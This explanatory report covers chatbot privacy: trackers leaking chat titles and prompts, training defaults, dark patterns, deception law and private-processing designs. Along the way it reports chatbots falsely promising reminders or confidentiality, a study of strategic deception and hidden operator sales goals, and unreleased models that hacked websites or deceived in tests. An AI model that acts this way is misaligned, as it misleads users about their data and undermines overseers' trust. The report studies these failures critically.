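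In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing 42 chatbot services that May and recording everything the browser sent out. They asked the general chatbots about the weather and finding a dentist, and asked each education, health or legal service one general and one sensitive question from its field. They then searched the traffic to tracking companies for the questions, the titles and the email addresses they had registered with.

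| | General chatbots | Education, health and legal chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Services tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the user's prompt word for word | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent the title or prompt and the email address to the same company | 8 | 7 |

Twenty-one services passed on titles, and nine of those also passed on prompts. Some services scrambled the email address into a fixed code, but a company that already has the address can produce the same code and compare the two. Google received more than 40% of all tracking requests from the general chatbots.

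The specialised services did no better than the general ones, although people take more sensitive questions to them. AI Lawyer sent the chat title and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. However, only one of the seven health services, a companion mode of iAsk, passed on any of the conversation. The test question was about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

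The prompts leaked in two main ways. You.com put the user's question into the page's web address, which trackers routinely collect. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, a Microsoft tool called Clarity captured the text as the user entered it. Clarity reconstructs what a visitor saw and did, to help designers find faults in a page. The researchers also tested which actions triggered the trackers, and found that switching to an earlier conversation exposed its title on all nine services tested, while scrolling and clicking added little. On Writesonic, deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

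Bekos's count of nine chatbots that share prompts may be too low. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, none of which is among Bekos's nine, sent Clarity both the question and readable parts of the reply. These three chatbots may have changed between the two studies, or Bekos's search may have missed text that Clarity had compressed, which Jazlan and colleagues unpacked before searching.

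Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 services shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the chat's address or identifying number. Gemini was one of the three that contacted no outside company, but this is partly because Google owns both Gemini and Google Analytics, which received Gemini's page titles. Private modes greatly reduced the tracking, so a temporary chat can give users a benefit that its label doesn't mention.

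Oliveira and colleagues examined nine leading services. Cornelißen's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026) lists them as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. All nine used at least one advertising or tracking service, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity among the services that did so.

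Refusing cookies helped less than users might expect. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after the researchers declined cookies. An active service doesn't necessarily receive anything from the conversation, so this figure doesn't show how many chats leaked. Rijo also reports that shared Grok pages sent TikTok a screenshot of the chat, and that Spain's data protection authority has asked for a European-level review.

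None of these studies shows that anybody at Google, Meta or TikTok read a conversation. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner makes this objection to an earlier report by Oliveira's institute, which had itself conceded the point. ndurner adds that a leaked address could have let a tracking company open the chat only on Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity. On a service that requires a login, the address shows only that a particular person returned to a particular conversation, so not every leaked address should be described as a leaked chat. But a leaked title can reveal private information even if nobody opens the conversation, as the nurse's title would reveal the diagnosis.

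The leaks were probably mostly accidental. Bekos and colleagues traced them to ordinary tracking tools that companies had installed as they would on a shop's website, where a page title might be "Men's Running Shoes". ChatGPT and Grok removed those trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers wrote to it. Four other services passed the warning to their teams.

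Users can partly protect themselves by blocking trackers in the browser. Safari and Firefox have some protection built in, but Chrome did not when Jazlan and colleagues ran their tests. Blocking them does not affect what the chatbot company does with the text.

### Training, staff and advertisers

Users are more likely to expect the company to read their chats than any other reader, but they may not expect everything it does with them. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some offered no way to opt out.

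Christakis found the same default in February 2026 at the five companies he examined, including the makers of Grok and DeepSeek. On at least two services, one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could override a user's opt-out for the entire conversation, without any notice. The thumb is borrowed from social media, where it expresses an opinion, so a user who has opted out has no reason to suspect that clicking it also gives permission.

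All five companies also reserve the right to have people read chats. Only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, so on the other four the nurse would have had to learn about human review elsewhere. The companies' documents don't show how often staff read conversations.

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its free and cheaper Go plans. Personalised ads are on by default, and if memory is also on, ChatGPT can use past chats and saved memories to choose them. A user who asked in March for help planning a kitchen could therefore see an ad for cookers in May, during a chat about something else. The user might think this was a coincidence, or conclude that OpenAI had sold the earlier chat to a shop.

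All five companies promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. But three of the five services, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, were among the 21 that sent chat titles to trackers three months later. A company can keep a promise not to sell chats and still send their titles to trackers. Chatbot companies that sell ads have a further reason to use trackers, because advertisers want to know whether people who saw an ad went on to buy something.

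### Where a user would have to look

Companies disclose most of these practices, but seldom in the chat window.

| Possible reader | Did the company disclose it? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, through a shared Claude chat (July 2026) | Not clearly | The share window mentioned only "anyone with the link" |
| People and systems that train models | Yes | Privacy policies and help pages, and account settings where the company offers an opt-out |
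| Human reviewers | Yes | Privacy policies and help pages, and on Gemini the chat interface |
| ChatGPT's advertising system | Yes | OpenAI's announcements and advertising controls |
| Tracking companies | Only that trackers measure things such as page views and clicks | Privacy and cookie policies |

Finding the answers takes persistence. King and colleagues counted at least six separate documents that governed what OpenAI did with chats.

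Even after reading all the policies, the nurse would not know the most important fact about trackers, which is that a page view on a chatbot can carry the subject of the conversation. The policies that Bekos and colleagues read mentioned page views, clicks and the length of visits, but none acknowledged this. Several companies stated that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their pages were collecting chat titles. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, Aniketh Girish, one of Oliveira's co-authors, said of users that "there is nothing visible in the interface that would tell them". To find out, the nurse would have to record what the browser sends, as the researchers did.

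## Dark patterns, honest errors and the law on deception

The companies whose chat pages sent titles to trackers probably didn't intend to. Other misleading cues bring a company benefits such as training data or longer conversations, which makes them harder to explain as accidents. Outsiders can rarely find out why a designer chose a cue, so researchers and regulators tend to judge it by its effects.

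### A promise, an icon and a default setting

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices or beliefs against their interest. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of companion apps, uses a more exact definition by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, in which the interface must change the choices people have or distort the information they get, and the designer must benefit at the user's expense. Because the designer's intent doesn't matter, an honest error can be a dark pattern, but only if the designer gains from it.

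| Cue | What it distorts | What the company gains | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model promises a reminder that no software will send | Information | Very little | A dose of medicine |
| An incognito icon marks a chat that the company keeps for 30 days | Information | Perhaps more use, but no training data | Control over a copy they don't know about |
| The company trains on chats unless the user opts out | Choice | Text for later models | The chance to keep that text out of a finished model |

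The training default is the clearest dark pattern in the table, although it involves no false statement. The company chose it and benefits from every user who never finds the setting.

Whether an invented promise is a dark pattern depends on the product around it. The promised reminder is plainly false, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to want ChatGPT to invent timers. In other cases, a similar promise can benefit the company. The forum user who waited a month for a radio play paid for another month of ChatGPT, and a therapist character that promises secrecy may draw out text that its company then uses for training.

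Chatbot companies borrowed the incognito icon from browsers, whose users already misunderstood it. Incognito mode protects people more than an ordinary chat does, and the company gives up the chance to train on those chats, so the icon looks more like a careless convention than a trick. It would be harder to excuse a company that knew how people read the icon and still didn't show on screen how long it keeps the chats.

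### Settings that relied on a wrong mental model

An early study connected dark patterns in ChatGPT with mistaken ideas about how it works. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *“It’s a Fair Game”, or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and found that 14 had never heard that they could opt out of training. At the time, ChatGPT had a single switch for "Chat history & training", so anyone who used it to refuse training also lost their saved chats. People could refuse training and keep their history by submitting a form, but it was linked from a help article that none of the participants found. Several preferred to leave training on. One said the arrangement was "like something mandatory".

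Eight participants thought the company used their messages only to judge the quality of its answers. They had trouble seeing how their details could appear in a reply to someone else, which is one of the risks that opting out removes. People who believed this had little reason to look for the opt-out setting, while the prospect of losing their chat history discouraged those who understood the risk better.

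The study didn't test the settings without the combined switch, so it can't show how many more people would have opted out. There may not be many. Most participants remained unconcerned after the researchers explained that models can memorise training text and repeat it, often because they believed they had shared nothing sensitive. Many were also happy to help improve the system, and those people lose nothing from the default. But a company could identify them by asking everyone at sign-up, with neither answer already selected.

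OpenAI has since separated the two settings. Temporary chats now work roughly as six participants had expected, letting users exclude one conversation at a time, as in a browser's incognito mode.

### What newer tests of chatbots catch

DarkBench, a set of test conversations, tests for six behaviours: flattery, favouring particular brands, encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend, implying human feelings or memories, slipping in changes the user didn't ask for, and producing harmful content. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, report that such behaviour appeared in roughly half of DarkBench conversations across 14 models. None of the six covers a chatbot's claims about who keeps the conversation.

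Tests of language models have a similar gap. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 benchmarks that bear on deception. All 50 tested for false statements, but only nine tested for omissions and three touched on true statements that mislead. "Anyone with the link" was a true statement of that sort, and a model that repeated it would pass most of these tests.

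Rauh and colleagues looked at the whole product instead. In November 2025 they recorded scripted sessions with five popular companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, and marked every dark pattern they saw. Linky, Nomi and Replika made misleading claims about their characters' abilities, such as having "infinite" memory. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade offer when the user clicked to read them. Replika's character kept a diary of what it had done while the user was away. All five apps had at least one default setting that used up the user's time or money or reduced their privacy, such as a public profile.

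The researchers counted 87 cases in which an app distorted information. Only seven were outright false, and another 18 were misleading. In 54 cases the information was missing or unclear, often about prices. A rule that banned only false statements would have covered about one case in twelve. These counts depend on what the annotators noticed and on how they divided one screen into several cases, so small differences between apps mean little. The researchers didn't test what users believed.

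### Whether anyone meant to mislead

Nobody at the company writes a chatbot's individual sentences, so a false one can have several causes. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The same transcript could result if the model lacked the facts and produced something plausible, if its training had rewarded agreement with users, or if it was pursuing an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call the last case strategic deception, and they use the term behavioural deception for misleading output that is only a side effect of training.

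Researchers can learn more by changing the model's situation and checking whether the falsehoods change. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they told models how their runtime worked. The models made fewer empty promises as a result, which suggests that the promises came from missing information more than from a hidden aim.

Sometimes the aim belongs to the business that runs the chatbot. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines assistants whose operator has given them a sales goal hidden from customers, who would see only fluent advice. The operator can put the goal in the standing instructions, which developers train models to rank above the user's wishes. The study tests 15 models from five families to see whether an auditor can detect such a goal from outside.

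Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an aim at all. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, writes that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and when this serves some ulterior end of the robot or of someone behind it. Danaher separates such deception by subject, and chatbots supply examples of each:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the machine. Meta's "therapyy" character made a claim of this sort when it described a conversation as protected by law.
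- Superficial state deception suggests an ability or inner state that the machine lacks. Examples are "I missed you", and "I'll remind you at nine" from a chatbot with no scheduler.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability that the machine has. Danaher discusses a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. A character that promises "just between you and me" while its company stores every message comes close.

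Danaher argues that superficial state deception is mostly not deception. People can judge whether a partner loves them only from how the partner behaves, so they should judge a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares in the same way. On his view, a signal misleads only if it conflicts with the rest of the machine's behaviour. Many readers will reject this argument when a machine says "I missed you". But even if Danaher is right about feelings, his argument does not excuse a false promise to send a reminder at nine o'clock, because the user can check whether it arrives.

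Danaher judges hidden state deception most harshly, calling it betrayal, but allows that concealment may be acceptable when it serves a greater good. Companies that keep temporary chats for a while to investigate fraud or abuse can claim such a good. Keeping the copies helps those investigations, but letting users think there are none does not, particularly when the company's own help pages give the retention period.

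Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception does not require intention. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief, and hold that deception by robots is wrong when it harms people or society. By their account, ChatGPT deceived the TechRadar editor who waited overnight for a spreadsheet it had promised. Danaher would call this deception only if the promise served someone's ulterior purpose, which seems unlikely. American consumer law is closer to Sharkey and Sharkey's view.

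### The American test, applied to a promise of secrecy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about the product. This definition does not require intent to deceive.

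A Character.AI therapist character promised Hengesbach and Winters that everything would stay "just between you and me". This is an express claim, so its words establish its meaning, and the FTC need not show that it fooled any particular person. When reasonable consumers could take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. A user could easily take the promise to cover the company, even if Character.AI argued that it meant only that the character tells nobody.

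The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, here people looking for a therapist. It doesn't hold companies responsible for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Believing a therapist character's promise of confidentiality is far more reasonable, because real therapists make the same promise. Character.AI's best argument is its permanent warning to treat what characters say as fiction. But a user who knows the therapist is invented can still believe the chat is private, because the privacy of the chat itself isn't obviously part of the fiction.

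The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health are material. Without that presumption, a regulator might struggle to prove that a chatbot's promise to forget changed users' behaviour, though the FTC accepts a reliable consumer survey or credible testimony as evidence. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel found no clear evidence that people disclose more to a chatbot that makes this promise, and many people confide in companies they distrust.

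The promise therefore seems to meet all three conditions. The weakest point is whether it counts as the company's statement. The FTC's policy covers what a sales representative tells a customer, but the agency wrote it decades before software could produce sentences that no employee had approved. Character.AI could argue that a user created the character and the model improvised. But a sentence misleads users just as much when no person wrote it, and the company runs the model and decides what characters may say.

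A case can still be easier to prove if the seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, because the FTC then presumes that the claim was material. Consumer groups complained about such promises in June 2025, before the five therapists made theirs, so Character.AI could hardly say it had no warning.

An incognito icon would be a harder case because it suggests privacy without words. The FTC may then want evidence of what reasonable consumers infer from it, and an experiment comparing chat windows with and without the icon could provide that. Design alone can mislead, and the FTC (2016) has applied the same test for deception to advertisements with a deceptive format.

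The FTC does pursue false claims about what AI can do. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening", which it alleged they had falsely claimed to offer (FTC, 2026). The alleged false claim was about a service the firms were selling, so the case did not address statements improvised by a model.

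### Whether terms and disclaimers are enough

Companies can reply that they disclose the facts. OpenAI has argued in court that a user consented to terms that allowed it to pass on her prompts, and every major provider publishes a privacy policy. The reply has some force, because a retention schedule doesn't fit on a button and the FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive. When the FTC assesses a claim, it considers how conspicuous the qualifying information is and whether people can find it elsewhere.

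But the FTC also warns that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline, and that disclaimers included as a formality may not help either. In the therapist's case, the promise of secrecy is the headline and the privacy policy is the fine print. TJLP (2025), a legal group that joined the June 2025 complaint, points out that Character.AI's and Meta's own terms forbid users from seeking medical advice from chatbots, although both companies hosted characters that posed as therapists.

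A court could agree with Judge Rakoff's ruling on privilege in *Heppner* and still find that another company's chatbot had misled its users. He held that Anthropic's privacy policy left a user with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, but he was deciding whether prosecutors could read the chats, and Claude had not promised to keep them secret.

Disclosures may not change what people believe. Most of the people Kwesi's team interviewed never read privacy policies, and the 2018 browser study showed that people can read an explanation without understanding it.

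The timing of a warning about dark patterns may matter more than its completeness. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. Some were briefed on such tactics beforehand, others received warnings as the tactics appeared, and a control group received neither. The control group went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 53.7% among people given simple warnings as the tactics appeared. The briefings produced no significant reduction, although with about 30 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one.

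Terms of service resemble the briefing because users see them once, before they need them. A line beside the text box is more like the warning. The experiment concerned recommendations rather than privacy, though, and even a well-placed label can fail. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which marking products as "Sponsored" did not significantly weaken the chatbot's influence. The disclaimer defence is therefore strongest for a short, specific notice next to the cue, such as a retention period under an incognito icon, and weakest when a company relies on a policy page to undo an explicit promise.

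### New laws and investigations

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a different kind of notice, which tells users they are not talking to a human. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires this notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires it when a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that users can sue under the California law without waiting for a regulator, and that Connecticut's SB 5 adds further limits on companion apps.

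These notices, like the "This is A.I." label on a companion, leave out who stores the conversation and whether the company can replace the model. Two 2025 laws on mental-health chatbots go further. Utah limits companies' ability to sell or share what users type, with some exceptions. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. That threshold is much higher than the one in the American test, and an incognito icon is unlikely to meet it. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through interface design, but it defines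 platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, which fits a gallery of shared characters better than a private chat.

Regulators have also used older laws. Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law, in a decision that criticised its age checks. In one of three US actions on 14 October 2026, forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' investigation had identified potential privacy and consumer protection violations, and mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists and doctors.

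Also that day, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack. The lawsuits are mainly about physical and psychological harm, but the states treat a chatbot's friendly manner as part of the deception.

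*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI on the same Wednesday, after incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages. Although misleading icons and promises did not prompt the inquiry, the agency also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which it would need to compare what the companies tell users with what their systems do. The FTC has not accused either company of deception.

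On 26 October the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

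## Making the interface match the system

A company can close a cue gap, whether or not a regulator requires it, by correcting the cue or by making the system do what the cue suggests. If a chatbot has no scheduler, the company can stop it from promising reminders or add a scheduler. If the company keeps copies of incognito chats, it can print the retention period beneath the incognito icon or stop keeping copies. Correcting the cue usually costs less, but users still don't get what the cue suggested. The nurse would have a good reason not to mention the epilepsy, but still couldn't mention it without a copy being kept.

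### Warnings at the moment of typing

Gemini's warning about human reviewers appears where users decide what to type, and Christakis treats it as the benchmark for other companies. But users can't learn from a general warning whether anyone has read a particular chat. He therefore also recommends that companies notify users, where feasible, when a chat goes to a human reviewer, or at least let them check a log. A company investigating fraud would be unlikely to want to notify the suspect, so it might have to leave some reviews out of the log.

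Christakis doubts that warnings are enough, because the chatbot's fluent, counsel-like manner still encourages people to confide in it. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, he describes asking the five chatbots in his study how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users. Each one first rated the risk as very low and then recommended precautions, such as giving the idea a code name or moving the work to a model on the user's own computer, so someone who read only the opening lines would be reassured.

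A more specific warning points out personal details in the message the user is about to send. Nezhad and colleagues built a panel that did this in their copy of ChatGPT. When a student pressed send, the panel listed any names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth in the message. It offered to replace each with a label or an invented value, and could also make an address or date of birth less specific. Two buttons led to the settings for training and memory.

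In the first session, without the panel, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody looked for the settings. In the second session, with the panel, three masked everything it flagged, five masked some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The tenth barely used the chatbot. Five students used at least one of the two settings. Convenience seems to have mattered a good deal. One student said they wouldn't normally mask anything but did so here because it took only a click.

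The researchers set the panel to ignore health and financial details, to see whether students would protect these themselves. Only one tried. Four others noticed unflagged details such as a bank account number, or suspected that there were some, and left them in, even though a note on the panel said its list might be incomplete. In the nurse's case, the panel would flag a name and a date of birth but not "epilepsy", and the nurse might take the missing flag to mean that the sentence was safe to send. A commercial version would also miss some of the details it was meant to catch. The researchers' panel recognised every listed detail, but only in test documents they had written themselves. Real chats are harder, and the model that Mollaeefar's team ran on them missed many of the private ones.

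The settings could also reassure people too much. One student stopped masking details after turning off training and memory, reasoning that the company had promised not to train on the text. But a company can still store a chat or have staff read it after a user opts out of training. The memory switch was also misleading. In the copy, turning memory off made the model ignore everything except the latest message, unlike ChatGPT's memory setting, and one of the two students who used the switch hadn't expected the chatbot to lose track of the conversation.

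In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) surveyed the same ten students at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. Beforehand, three students mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves, and afterwards all ten did. The number who suggested leaving sensitive material out fell from ten to four, and the number who mentioned opting out of training fell from two to one. The students mostly remembered the technique shown in the panel. Seven also said the study had made them think more about privacy, but the researchers did not check what they later typed into their own chatbots.

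### Memory editors and standing rules

Memory pages correct mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot has stored, but only if people find them. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 regular AI users a chat app with a memory editor. Each person sent a prepared message based on something they had once regretted telling a chatbot, then had to act as if they didn't want the app to keep it. Only three found the editor. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation.

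The obvious way to delete a memory in a chat window is to ask the chatbot to forget it, but the reply "I've forgotten that" is no more reliable than "I'll remember that". One of the three people who found the memory editor deleted both the memories and the conversation to "cover my bases", and still wasn't sure that the chatbot couldn't use the information.

Xu and colleagues also asked what people would want a chatbot to forget. They collected 179 cases from 146 American adults and sorted them into 15 categories. Four resemble the data that European law protects most strongly: health, sex and the body, ethnic and cultural background, and religious, political or other beliefs. Seven concern a person's circumstances, namely identifying details, finances, legal proceedings, career, romantic relationships, family, and tense relationships with others. The other four are emotional vulnerability,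 a negative view of oneself, traumatic events, and stigmatized activities.

The list goes well beyond the subjects that Claude leaves out of its memory by default, and its boundaries depend on context. A user may be happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. No new category appeared in the last 36 cases, so the list is probably fairly complete for people like the participants. The list doesn't show how common each regret is, because the researchers recruited only people who had at least one.

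The researchers built the categories into a system called FENCE. All 15 are on by default, and users choose once which to protect. A small model checks each message. If it finds a protected subject, the app keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless the user decides otherwise. A banner above the text box names the category and shows the chat's status. Unlike a temporary chat, which users have to choose before they type, FENCE can act after someone has said more than they meant to.

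The same 15 people used the app with and without FENCE, in varying order. With it, their median rating rose from 3 to 4 for trust and from 3.5 to 4.5 for how well they understood the app's memory. Reported effort did not clearly fall. Some of the trust came from the banner alone. One person said that seeing a protected status gave them "some kind of security", though they had no way of knowing what the software had done with the text.

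Their trust was justified as far as memory went. But Google's Gemini wrote the replies, so the text of a "vanishing" chat still left the researchers' computer, and Xu and colleagues state that their design does not cover the provider's own copies, staff access or training. A user who took "vanishing" to mean that no copy remained would be wrong, just as with an incognito icon. One participant proposed testing FENCE by opening a new chat and asking about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one. That is a sensible check of the memory, but it can't reveal a copy in the provider's logs.

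FENCE also makes mistakes. In a test on 1,300 messages, its model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 18% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed only 6%, but its labels were wrong about as often. Roughly four in five of the test messages were sensitive by design, so false alarms would make up a larger share of its labels in everyday use, where fewer messages are sensitive. Each false alarm removes a whole conversation from memory, and one participant pointed out that a long-running chat may contain months of unrelated material.

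### Chatbots whose provider cannot read the chat

Some users want actual privacy, not just an interface that tells them more clearly that they lack it. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information.

The simplest way to give users the privacy an interface suggests is to run the model on their own phone or laptop. If the app sends nothing out, the company has no text to keep, review or hand to a court, although anyone who can unlock the device may be able to read the chat. Users can partly check that the app sends nothing out by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the chatbot still answers, but the app could upload the conversation later.

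Models small enough to run this way are weaker and can make more false promises and claims. When Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, which Xu and colleagues ran on their own computer, it made them far more often than the much larger GPT-6.1 Sol. The nurse could discuss epilepsy with a model on a laptop without giving any company a copy of the conversation, but the model might promise a reminder that never comes.

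Stronger models need the provider's servers, which normally receive the text in readable form. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a server's hardware that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the company running the server. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how a chat can use one:

1. The user's device and the sealed area agree on a secret key.
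2. The sealed area proves that it is a genuine chip running in its protected mode, a step called attestation.
3. The device encrypts each message, and the software decrypts it only inside the sealed area, where the model writes its reply.

They proposed this because other privacy techniques either made the answers worse or were slower by several orders of magnitude.

Meta adopted the approach for WhatsApp. The aim, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), is to let people use AI on their messages without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read them. An outside relay conceals who sent each request, and the system holds the messages in temporary memory only while it processes them, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Fastly operates the relay and Cloudflare keeps a log of the software that Meta has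 approved for the sealed area. Such a log makes it harder for Meta to swap in a different program unnoticed.

In May 2026, Meta used the same technology for a chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* states that nobody, including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat with Meta AI, that the company doesn't save the conversations, and that messages disappear by default. It correctly adds that rival incognito modes let the provider see both questions and answers. The Character.AI therapists' promise that a chat is "just between you and me" was false, but the same promise would be close to true here if the system works as described.

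Specialists have to check whether the system works as described. Before launching the WhatsApp features, Meta had two security firms examine it, and together they found 49 issues. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 of these, eight of them of high severity, found in 12 weeks of work. One was that attestations were not guaranteed to be recent, so an attacker could in principle reuse an old proof. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that several of the flaws undermined WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all.

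The audits are good evidence that Meta let outsiders closely examine its system, and also that a sincere claim of "nobody can read this" can be false until someone examines the system. They covered the 2025 version, which summarised messages. Quartz (2026) reports that those earlier features ran on smaller models than Incognito Chat does, so the results don't automatically apply to it.

Some companies advertise end-to-end encryption, which in a messaging app means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. With a chatbot, the recipient is a computer that has to process readable text, so users can't tell from the term who controls that computer. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder Moxie Marlinspike, keeps the encryption keys on the user's device and runs the model in secure hardware, according to heise online's *Confer*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder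 is building a private chatbot* adds that people with the right skills can check the code Confer runs.

Proton's chatbot, Lumo, also encrypts saved chats. But a participant in the forum thread *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* objects that Proton's servers can access the text before encrypting it. Encryption of that kind protects old conversations from a later breach or court order, but users would still have to trust Proton not to read messages as they arrive.

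### Sealed Mode and its exceptions

Christakis proposes Sealed Mode, a separate part of a chatbot for the most sensitive subjects, beginning with health. The company would not train on these chats, use them for advertising, or randomly sample them for staff to read, and it would delete them quickly. Any human access would need a defined reason and leave a record. Encryption and, where feasible, secure hardware would back up these rules, so that users would not have to rely on a policy the company could change.

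Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could, with the user's permission, keep a health profile of conditions, medicines and allergies between conversations. The user could read and delete the profile, and the rest of the chatbot could not use it. The nurse could record the epilepsy there and ask about a new prescription a month later.

One objection is that people would also use such a mode to get help with crimes. Christakis answers that the mode could refuse questions outside its intended subject, run automated checks for emergencies such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and pass the chat to a person only in rare, documented cases. Limiting the subject helps prevent fraud but does little about danger to life, because a chatbot for health and wellbeing is where people would describe wanting to hurt themselves or someone else.

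If staff can open a chat in an emergency, the company can't truthfully claim that nobody else can read it, and a court may be able to order the company to use the same access. But without that access, staff can't raise an alert like the one OpenAI gave the FBI about the man in Florida. Meta has chosen not to have access. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that Incognito Chat would err on the side of refusing requests that seemed harmful or illegal.

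A refusal doesn't summon help, and if the chatbot fails to refuse, no evidence remains. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at Surrey University, told the BBC that this risked a lack of accountability for the AI's answers. Families who sue over a death have relied on chat logs, but here neither they nor Meta could recover them. The lack of logs therefore protects the company as well as the user. A court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 could require even the short-term logs that Christakis would allow for security to be kept past their deletion date.

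A reasonable compromise is to keep the emergency exception and state it next to the text box, as a therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at a first appointment. "Private unless someone is in danger" is a weaker promise than Meta's, but a company could keep it and still respond to a threat. Someone outside the company would also need to check that staff used the exception only for emergencies. Christakis lists several possibilities, from a technical standard to a regulator's seal, without choosing one.

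### What each option asks of the user

| Option | Who can still read the text | Cost to the user | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning, as on Gemini | The provider | A line to read, and perhaps a question not asked | Comparison of interfaces, not a user test |
| Panel before sending | The provider, except for masked details | A pause at each flagged message, and names to restore in the reply | Ten students |
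| Memory editor | The provider | Finding the page and deleting entries one by one | 15 people, as the baseline for FENCE |
| Standing rules, as in FENCE | The provider | One setup, and some useful chats forgotten | The same 15 people |
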